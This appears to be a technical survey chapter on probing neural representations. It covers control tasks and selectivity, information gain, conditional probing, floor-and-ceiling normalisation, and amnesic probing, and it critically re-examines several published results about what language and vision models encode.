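In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the representation and changed the labels. Their control tasks assign each distinct word one random label, which stays the same in every context. For parts of speech, each word's label is one of 45 tags, chosen at random with common tags more likely. "Cat" might always be labelled a preposition and "run" always a number. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to identify the word from its vector and learn its label in training. Voita and Titov later used these control tasks to test codelength.

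The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are results for the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes tag real words about equally well, but the largest could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

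Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control task, the correct answer for each word was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. They still thought such a network might be the right choice, because their simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task and probably missed some of the structure.

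Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer and rely on word identity when they predict tags.

Control tasks are still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. One of Hewitt and Liang's own results is a reason for caution. They passed ELMo's input word vectors through a recurrent network that had random weights and so had learned nothing about grammar. A linear probe on the output had an accuracy of 96.3% and a selectivity of 20.6, which was not far below the selectivity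 of ELMo's first layer.

Controls can also test whether a probe relies on a cue other than the word, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching will succeed, where patching means copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run of the model. Patching works more often with early states than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain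 their scores.

### What selectivity measures in bits

Pimentel and colleagues objected that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising vocabulary, even though memorising vocabulary is part of knowing a language. This happens because the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label that a word had in the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. The control task also gives a word like "love" the same label in every sentence, but the real task is interesting mainly for such ambiguous words.

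*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. Its probe was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the representation can't contain random labels.

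The assumption is false in information-theoretic terms. A control label is a function of the word, so any vector that determines the word also determines the label. This matters for the analysis by Zhu and Rudzicz in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, which measures selectivity by log loss instead of accuracy. Write C for the random label, q_C for its probe, and K_C and K for the expected KL penalties of the two probes. Each loss is a conditional entropy plus a penalty, so

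L(q_C) − L(q) = H(C|R) − H(Y|R) + K_C − K

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that C is independent of R, which makes H(C|R) equal to H(C). If the random and real labels also have the same entropy, the difference becomes

L(q_C) − L(q) = I(R;Y) + K_C − K

In this analysis, selectivity estimates the mutual information with an error of K_C − K. Comparing two representations gives an error of the same form, and Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent.

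Independence holds if every occurrence of a word draws a fresh random label, but Hewitt and Liang give each word one label for good. If the vector determines the word, H(C|R) is then zero, and the difference is

L(q_C) − L(q) = K_C − K − H(Y|R)

The mutual information no longer appears. If both probes were perfect, the penalties would be zero and selectivity would be zero or negative. A positive value means the random labels were harder for this kind of probe to fit than the real ones. For a fixed probe family, plenty of data and labels of equal entropy, selectivity equals the V-information about the real labels minus the V-information about the random ones. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable diagnostic of how easily a probe can use word identity, but a poor estimate of how much a representation reveals about grammar.

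Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with gain, the criterion of Pimentel and colleagues, across more than 10,000 probe settings. The rank correlations between the two were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They considered these correlations high enough to report close agreement, because switching from accuracy to log loss within either criterion gave correlations just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. A more natural reading is that all of these criteria rank probes quite differently.

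### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and simplify the input instead. A control function c turns the representation into something less informative, and the gain is the information lost:

G = I(R;Y) − I(c(R);Y) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R)

Their control functions identify the word from its vector in context and replace that vector with a fixed one for the word. In practice, a researcher can skip the first step and look the word up. Because c(R) is a function of R, H(Y|R) equals H(Y|R,c(R)), and the gain equals the conditional mutual information I(R;Y|c(R)). This is the information about Y that context adds once the word is known, and by the data-processing inequality it can't be negative.

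The study covered eleven languages and two kinds of fixed vector. FastText vectors were trained beforehand on large amounts of text, so words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The other vectors start out random and change only as the probe trains, so at first they convey nothing but the word's identity. Each estimate comes from the best of 50 trained probes. The table gives the estimated gains of multilingual BERT in bits.

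| Language | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over word identity | Grammatical relation, over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Marathi | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Urdu | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Telugu | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
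| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of the tags' entropy. The negative values, where BERT did worse than fastText, are estimation errors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes tagging a poor test of how a model uses context.

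The last column is for dependency labels, which specify the grammatical relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject. The probe received the vectors of both words. Context should matter more here, and BERT did better than fastText in every language. The largest gain was 0.55 bits, in English. The study describes this as at most 12% more information than the baseline, but the 12% is a share of the labels' entropy, 4.48 bits. The gains look small partly because fastText left little uncertainty to remove. For the English labels, fastText left 1.00 bit and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained when the probe had only the words without context. For English parts of speech, it removed 41%.

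The choice of baseline also has a large effect on the measured gain. In English, BERT's gain is 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 over the other fixed vectors, even though both kinds of vector identify the word and so in principle have the same mutual information with its tag. The gains differ because probes learn from limited data. When a word is missing from the training data, a probe on fastText can still guess its tag from similar words, but a probe on the other vectors cannot.

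For English, a more cautious estimate of the gain from context is also possible. Pimentel and colleagues counted how often each word had each tag, and from these counts estimated the conditional entropy of the tag given the word at 0.26 bits. A plug-in estimate like this is too low on average, while BERT's held-out loss of 0.23 bits is too high on average, so the difference of 0.03 bits tends to understate the true gain. In the other ten languages the same difference is negative, so it doesn't show whether context helped.

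### Conditioning on the baseline

Subtracting one probe's result from another's can mislead even when both probes are perfectly trained. For example, with eight equally likely tags numbered in binary from 000 to 111, a baseline B might contain the first two digits and a representation R only the third. B then has 2 bits of information about the tag and R has 1, so subtraction gives R a score of −1 bit, even though R contains the digit that B lacks.

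*Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the probe both. It estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

In the example, one bit of uncertainty remains after B and none after B and R together, so R gets its proper score of 1 bit. The procedure needs two probes:

1. Join the baseline vector and the representation end to end, written [B;R].
2. Train a probe on [B;R] and measure its loss on held-out data.
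3. Train a second probe from the same family on [B;0], with zeros in place of R, and measure its loss on the same held-out data.
4. Subtract the loss in step 2 from the loss in step 3.

The zeros are a placeholder, and any constant would work. As with ordinary V-information, the true value can't be negative if the family satisfies optional ignorance, which here has to hold for each of the two inputs.

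With unlimited predictors, conditioning gives the same answer as gain whenever B is a function of R, because R then already contains everything in B. A limited probe may be unable to recover B from R, and the two results then differ by

H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|B,R)

This is the amount that the baseline adds to the representation for that family. Subtraction charges the representation for it, and conditioning does not.

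The experiments used linear probes on English text. For ELMo, the baseline was the context-independent input layer. The results are in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, subtracting | Layer 1, conditioning | Layer 2, subtracting | Layer 2, conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
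| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Layer 2 holds 0.16 bits about parts of speech beyond the input layer when measured by subtraction, and 0.20 when measured by conditioning. The 0.04-bit difference is information that a linear probe could extract from the input layer but not from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang were therefore right that word identity distorts the comparison between the layers. When the probe also receives the input layer, most of layer 1's lead in grammar disappears, but layer 2 doesn't take the clear lead that selectivity had suggested.

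The sentiment figures for layer 1 show how precise these estimates are. The true value from conditioning can never be lower than the true value from subtraction, but here conditioning gives 0.17 bits and subtraction gives 0.18. The estimates therefore contain errors of about 0.01 bits, so the remaining 0.02-bit difference between the layers on parts of speech is hardly reliable.

In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditioning showed that only the information already in the input layer fades, while information from context persists much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same trends.

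The probe on [B;R] needs more training data than the probe on [B;0] because it has more weights to learn. With 17 tags and a representation of 1,024 components, a linear probe has 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 extra parameters. With 100,000 training words, these would raise its held-out loss by about 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits, according to the k/2N rule. That would cancel more than half of a true gain of 0.20 bits, so a small conditional gain from a small corpus may reflect the size of the corpus more than what the model encodes.

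### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A conditional gain of 0.2 bits could be nearly all of the uncertainty that remains after the baseline, or only a small part of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each probe score between two reference points. These scores are mostly R², the share of a numerical property's variance that a prediction explains.

- The floor is the best R² that anyone could reach from a restricted set of information, O, which the researcher chooses in advance.
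- The ceiling is the best R² that anyone could reach from the model's full input.
- The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor.

The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For one family of predictors, R² is V-information divided by the variance of the property. The variance cancels in the ratio, so U doesn't depend on the unit of measurement.

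Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies of one effect. Each input gives an effect estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ² for each of 32 studies. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the model is not given. An ideal analyst would weight each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), which requires inferring τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target is the log of the sum of these weights. The restricted information is the list of sampling variances, which contains no information about τ². Garg generated the data and so could calculate the floor and the ceiling almost exactly.

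The test then moved the trained model to data in which sampling noise was a much larger part of the total variation.

| | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Ceiling | 0.822 | 0.466 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The shares are

(0.64 − 0.012) / (0.822 − 0.012) = 0.78

(0.40 − 0.092) / (0.466 − 0.092) = 0.82

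The probe's score fell by 38%, but the ceiling fell by 43% because noisier studies contain less information about τ². The share rose from 0.78 to 0.82, which is less than the variation between training runs, so it is reasonable to conclude that it stayed about the same. Without the ceiling, the lower score would look like damage to the representation. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have missed this, because the fall in conditional gain with linear probes, from 0.58 to 0.31, doesn't show that the available information had also halved.

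A stable share doesn't mean the model coped well with the shift. The largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold. On familiar data, its error was 3% above that of an ideal analyst who knows τ², but on the shifted data it was about twice the analyst's. Some of that excess was unavoidable because the model had to infer τ² from noisier studies, but Garg didn't calculate how much.

The headroom can vanish because the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input hardly reveals that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. In the meta-analysis, the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by 0.08, so most of the loss came from the input.

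Floors can differ just as much between datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a statistic that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But sequencing depth alone (how thoroughly the instrument had read each cell) gave 0.60 on the first and only 0.13 on the second, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

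### Four published claims against a text-only floor

Garg applied the same test to four well-known claims about what language models represent. For each claim, the floor came from simple predictors trained on the same kind of labelled examples as the probe, but given only surface features of the input, such as counts of short strings of letters. For the board game Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Nobody knows the ceiling for the other claims, so Garg set it to 1. The scores below are R² for places and accuracy for everything else. Paired figures are for a smaller and a larger model, except in the last row, which covers four attributes.

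| Probed property | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
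| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97, 0.97 | 94%, 94% |
| Age, gender, education and status of users | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Too little headroom |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents where named places are. This claim holds for the world and the United States. Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount about location, since names differ between regions, but the probes recover most of the remaining information. The claim doesn't hold for New York City, where names often include a borough or a street number. There, the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error, and the smaller model's is below the floor.

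**Othello.** Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on lists of moves represents the state of the board. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs, so a disc's colour can change after it is placed. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc and ignores the flips. A linear probe for black and white does worse than this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. A linear probe is almost perfect when the labels are relative to the player about to move, as Nanda and colleagues later proposed, so the claim that the model represents the board still holds in that form.

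Marks and Tegmark reported a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Within most of their datasets, wording was a poor predictor of truth. But for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, it predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's accuracy when trained and tested on those statements is almost no evidence that it detects truth. Transfer to another subject is a much better test. Probes trained on the number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier trained on wording was at chance. Probes trained on statements about cities were 96% and 99% accurate on negated translations, compared with a floor of 50%.

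Those successes depended on varied training data. After training only on "larger than" statements, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 classified 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly, and the probe on the 70-billion model classified 55% correctly. The wording classifier got none of them right, because the correct answer for each pair of numbers is reversed. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something much closer to the order of the numbers than to truth. The claim still stands for probes trained on contrasting statements, but it is doubtful for probes trained on only one kind.

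**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversations did about as well on all four attributes. Language models had written these conversations to show the attribute in question. The published accuracies therefore neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users. Testing this would require conversations whose words don't reveal the attribute.

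### When the reference points are wrong

The ceiling is in the denominator of U, so underestimating it inflates the score. In Garg's results, the ceiling came out at 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82 when linear predictors supplied the reference points for the meta-analysis. A linear probe with an R² of 0.60 then appeared to recover 95% of the headroom, but it actually recovered 73%.

A representation can exceed a ceiling estimated with limited predictors, because computation can create V-information. In the exclusive-or example, a linear predictor on the raw input would put the ceiling at zero, but a linear probe on the next layer predicts the label almost perfectly. U is therefore safest when the researcher can calculate the ceiling from a known process, or when the input fully determines the property.

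Setting the ceiling to 1, as Garg did for the language models, avoids inflation from this source because it can only lower a positive score. An underestimated floor raises the score, and a stronger text classifier might have raised any of the floors in the table. The ratio also becomes erratic when the headroom is small. For user attributes it ranged from 0.27 to −1.17, although the probes and the floors never differed by more than a few percentage points. The raw scores are easier to interpret in such cases.

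Garg recommends choosing the restricted information before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors of increasing strength when none is the obvious choice. The choice of floor makes a large difference in Othello. A non-linear probe for black and white, with an accuracy of 0.89, recovered 72% of the headroom above a floor based on the square's position and the move number, 68% when the floor also included the last four moves, and 45% when it included who had placed every disc. A floor that predicted the flips even roughly would lower the share further.

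## What the measurements have shown about models

Several studies from 2026 use a trained predictor's success to measure what a model's representations contain. To judge their claims, we need to know whether errors make the estimates too high or too low, whether the family of predictors suits the question, and what the baseline is.

### Which features belong to which object

A vision model may detect red, blue, a square and a circle in an image without representing that the square is the red one. Keeping track of which features belong together is called the binding problem. Huang and colleagues used their images of coloured shapes to measure how well a vision transformer, DINOv2-Large, binds features. Each image contained 18 of 64 possible objects, in six colours and six shapes. The model computes one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector for the whole. The probes had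 to predict which objects were present, a target with 39.9 bits of entropy.

| Representation | Probe | Test loss (bits) | Information (bits) | Share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% |
| Summary vector | Four-layer network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors | Attention | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% |

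The quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of vector components and weights the products, did almost as well as a network with 46 times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues then forced the probe's weights to split into a colour part and a shape part. This cut the number of parameters to a sixth and raised the loss by only 2.4 bits. They concluded that the summary vector largely encodes an object as a product of a colour signal and a shape signal.

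The entropy is exact and the test losses are too high on average, so the information figures are too low. The patch vectors therefore contain at least about 36.8 bits. The paper's other main claim, that the summary vector encodes less than half of the information, would need an upper bound, which a probe can't give. The measurements show only that these probes could use less than half. The four-layer network gained only 1.5 bits over the quadratic probe, so a much better result may be hard to reach. But if every image has a different summary vector, the mutual information is the full 39.9 bits.

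The linear result also understates linear V-information, because the study subtracts the linear probes' loss from the true entropy instead of from the loss of linear probes that never see the image. A set of 64 probes that gave each object its overall probability of 18/64 would have a total loss of 54.9 bits. The linear probes also receive the labels of earlier objects, so without the image their loss would be between 39.9 and 54.9 bits. Their V-information is therefore between 5.7 and 20.7 bits.

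The result for patch vectors lacks a baseline. The attention probe learns which patches to weight, and it almost always gives the most weight to the patch that shows the object in question. The objects don't overlap, so a patch of a red square combines the colour and the shape before the model has computed anything. Running the same probe on the raw patches would show how much of the 36.8 bits the model contributed.

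Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the summary vector reveals about the objects beyond which colours and shapes are present. Let O be the list of objects and F the list of colours and shapes, with L_O and L_F as the probe losses. The estimate is

[H(O) − L_O] − [H(F) − L_F] = (39.9 − 20.6) − (7.0 − 1.6) = 13.9 bits

A worse probe for F would increase this figure, so it could be too high or too low. But the uncertainty about F can't be negative, so setting L_F to zero gives a lower bound of 12.3 bits. The conclusion that the vector contains binding information therefore holds.

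In rendered three-dimensional scenes, the corresponding share fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera moved lower and objects hid one another more. The drop may come from the images rather than the model, because an image contains less information about a scene when objects are hidden. The study doesn't calculate how much information the images contain.

### Reasoning without written steps

Language models usually reason in words, but in latent chain-of-thought they learn to reason in a series of vectors that they never convert to text. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) measured how much these vectors reveal about the written steps of a solution. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on arithmetic word problems in two ways. Outcome training rewarded only the final answer. Process training replaced the written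 steps with vectors one at a time, while the model still learned to write the remaining steps.

Some versions added a reconstruction or matching objective. Reconstruction required a decoder to reproduce the written step from its vector, and matching required the vector to be close to the average of the step's token embeddings.

The main probe was another GPT-2, trained on vectors from all the methods together. It received one vector and predicted the text of the corresponding step. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement with two smaller probes. The table gives each probe's loss and the model's accuracy on the word problems.

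| Training | Added objective | Loss, small transformer | Loss, two-layer network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Reconstruction | 0.375 | 1.310 | 34.9% |
| Process | None | 0.722 | 1.755 | 31.2% |
| Outcome | Reconstruction | 0.775 | 1.806 | 18.2% |
| Outcome | None | 0.824 | 1.861 | 18.3% |
| Outcome | Matching | 1.049 | 2.145 | 13.1% |
| Process | Matching | 1.097 | 2.194 | 23.2% |

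With two vectors per step, process training with reconstruction reached 39.1%, compared with 43.1% for a model that wrote out its steps and 18.7% for one that answered directly.

Across the six methods Chen and colleagues tested, lower probe loss tended to accompany higher reasoning accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.6. The two most accurate methods had the lowest losses, but process training with matching had the highest loss and the third-highest accuracy. Lower loss also accompanied higher accuracy on a logic task, where process training had a loss of 0.434 and an accuracy of 97.4%, while outcome training had 0.546 and 78.6%. These results are too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the information in the vectors strictly limits reasoning accuracy.

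The written steps are the same for every method, so their entropy cancels when we compare losses. Both small probes rank the methods in the same order, which makes the ranking fairly credible. The size of the losses is less credible, because one probe's losses are two to three and a half times the other's. There is also no baseline for a decoder that receives no vector. The decoder also receives the earlier tokens of each step, so it could compute "180" after "600*30/100=" without the vector. We therefore don't know how many bits the vectors add, or whether the worst ones add any.

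The lack of a baseline matters even more for the claim that information decays along the chain. The probe's loss rises from the first vector to the sixth, but the later steps may themselves be harder to predict, since only longer problems have a sixth step. Testing for decay requires knowing the entropy of the steps at each position.

Process training with reconstruction also has a low loss partly because it minimises nearly the same loss as the main probe, using a similar decoder. But the reconstruction objective doesn't guarantee a low loss, since adding it to outcome training barely helped.

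### Similarity between representations

V-information can also measure whether two networks represent their inputs alike. One established test is model stitching, which feeds vectors from a layer of one network into the later layers of another. A small trained function, the stitcher, converts the vectors to the second network's format. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved that the resulting rise in loss is a conditional V-information:

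I_V(R₂→Y|R₁) = max(0, loss with stitched R₁ − loss with R₂)

The family V consists of the second network's later layers, with or without a stitcher in front of them. A value of zero means that these layers can get from R₁ all the useful information they get from R₂. R₁ may still contain information that R₂ lacks, so establishing similarity requires testing in both directions.

The direction of the error is clear here, which is unusual for a difference between two losses. The second network's later layers stay fixed, so only the stitcher can fit badly. Apart from sampling noise, a poor fit makes the networks look more different on held-out data than they are.

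The study's other measure is R², the share of variance in one vector that can be predicted from the other. As an earlier section showed, R² is a form of V-information for predictors that output a normal distribution with a fixed width. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. Every pair scored as more similar when the family of allowed maps grew from rotations to rotations with rescaling, and again when it grew to arbitrary linear maps with a constant. Two layers can look different under rotation and nearly identical under a linear map, so a similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing which maps were allowed.

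In fully connected networks, the score for rotations with rescaling correlated closely with two similarity measures, CKA and RSA, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.912. Both measures compare how a network arranges the same set of inputs. Almudévar and Ortega therefore describe them as proxies for V-information. This is a reasonable interpretation, but a CKA score still doesn't give a number of bits or a bound.

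Two representations can also have a high similarity score when only one of them encodes the property of interest. Suppose R₂ has one component with a variance of 99 and another with a variance of 1, and only the second indicates whether a statement is true. If R₁ contains only the first component, it explains 99% of the variance in R₂ but has no information about truth. In the experiments, pairs with R² close to 1 almost always supported equally accurate classification, and so did many pairs with low R². The experiments compared accuracies rather than losses, so they didn't measure the conditional V-information in the theorem. They also included no transformers.

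### What survives into the output

A language model's last layer turns a hidden vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied how much detail about an image remains in the logits. They gave three vision-language models an image and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", and told them to answer in one word. They then used linear probes to predict properties of the object from the hidden vectors and from the logits. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B.

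| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Top 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Many logits, but only the 20 highest visible per query | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A linear probe can recover almost nothing about colour from the top two logits, which are usually those for "Yes" and "No", but it can recover nearly as much from a few dozen logits as from the hidden layer. Some companies let customers see the top 20 logits, and Fedzechkina and colleagues warn that these could leak private details of an image. A probe trained on as few as 100 queries beat chance.

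These results are accuracies, but Fano's inequality converts them into a bound in bits. For K equally common values and an error rate e,

H(Y|R) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If the eight colours are equally common, their entropy is 3 bits. An accuracy of 0.85 then means that at most 1.03 bits of uncertainty remain, so the hidden layer has at least 1.97 bits of information about the colour. The few dozen logits have at least 1.92 bits, and the top two have at least 0.001.

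The claim that details survive is well supported, since the measurements are lower bounds and the study compares every score with chance. The question sometimes names the colour, which could inflate the result, but the probes also recovered properties that the question didn't mention. The claim that the top two logits contain little else is weaker, because a linear classifier can do little with two numbers and a more flexible one might separate the colours better.

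### Emphasis that a model doesn't report

A probe can find information that a model doesn't give when asked. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested this with audiobooks. Software had labelled each word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent, based on how the reader spoke it. The task was to predict the label from the text alone.

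A linear probe on the best layer of Qwen3.8 27B was right for 66.7% of words. The model itself was right for 58.6% when asked directly, or 62.0% with 500 examples in the prompt. Giving every word its most common label also scores 62.0%. The study measures accuracy, not bits, but it has a good baseline in the same probe on the model's embedding layer, which represents each word without context. That probe reached 62.9%, so context added 3.8 percentage points. The information from context isn't special to the language model, since a recurrent network trained on random word vectors reached 66.6%, but Qwen's vectors make it available to a linear probe.

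The probe learned from about 116,000 labelled utterances and the prompted model from at most 500, which may make the comparison unfair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that the probe's training only makes it a more precise instrument. They also recalibrated the model's answers with up to 500 additional labelled utterances, but this raised accuracy only to 62.3%. The model's answers reflect context, but less fully than its vectors do. For words that are prominent in some contexts and not in others, AUROC was 0.69 for the probe, 0.63 for the prompted model and 0.52 for the embedding layer.

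I would put more weight on the measured gap than on the word "can't". The labels describe how one reader spoke, and the probe learns that meaning of emphasis in training, while the prompted model may be using a different one. Asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest didn't help, but other prompts might. Both methods produce probabilities, so comparing their log losses on the same words would express the gap in bits.

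Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, try to avoid having a probe learn from its labels. They train the language model itself with random rewards, which carry no information about the correct answers, and measure how much it improves. A maths question already determines its answer, so training can't add mutual information between them, but it can make the answer easier to extract. One partly trained version of OLMo-2, an open language model, rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on arithmetic in the best of 32 runs. However, choosing the best run by its accuracy uses information about the correct answers.

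### Decodable but irrelevant

A model doesn't necessarily use all the information a probe can find. Huang and colleagues warn that their probes may recover information that the model's later computations can't access.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed in a controlled experiment that probes can recover a linguistic property from a model's representations even when the property is useless for the model's task. The models learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using training data selected so that the property was irrelevant to the answer. Probes still recovered it from the models' vectors, sometimes with about 80% accuracy, and did about as well as on models trained with ordinary data. The probes' training and test data contained different target words, so memorised vocabulary can't explain the result.

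### Removing a property and observing the model

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the vectors and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses, by projecting the vectors onto the remaining space.
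3. Repeat with new classifiers until they do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how well it predicts words.

Removing directions can hurt performance regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%.

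| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
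| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations worsened its word predictions far more than removing random directions did, which suggests that BERT uses this information. Probes identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not worsen BERT's word predictions.

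This test covers only the output layer, and BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly when BERT predicts a word from context.

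The results for grammatical relations show a weakness of the method. Removing these relations required removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, which left little other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated such tests and found that, for grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, random removal did more damage than the original method. The original method therefore couldn't show that BERT uses either property, but two gentler methods could show this. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE removes all linearly decodable information about the property while changing the vectors as little as possible. With mean projection, removing the property consistently did more damage than random removal.

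### Tests of use in recent models

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) also used LEACE and got a negative result. Erasing information about dust from one part of the model lowered a probe's R² for dust from 0.264 to 0.014, but the model's predictions for the dustiest fifth of the data got no worse than after a control erasure based on shuffled labels. The experiment could have detected an effect, because erasing a signal that should affect the predictions lowered their R² by 0.019 more than the control did.

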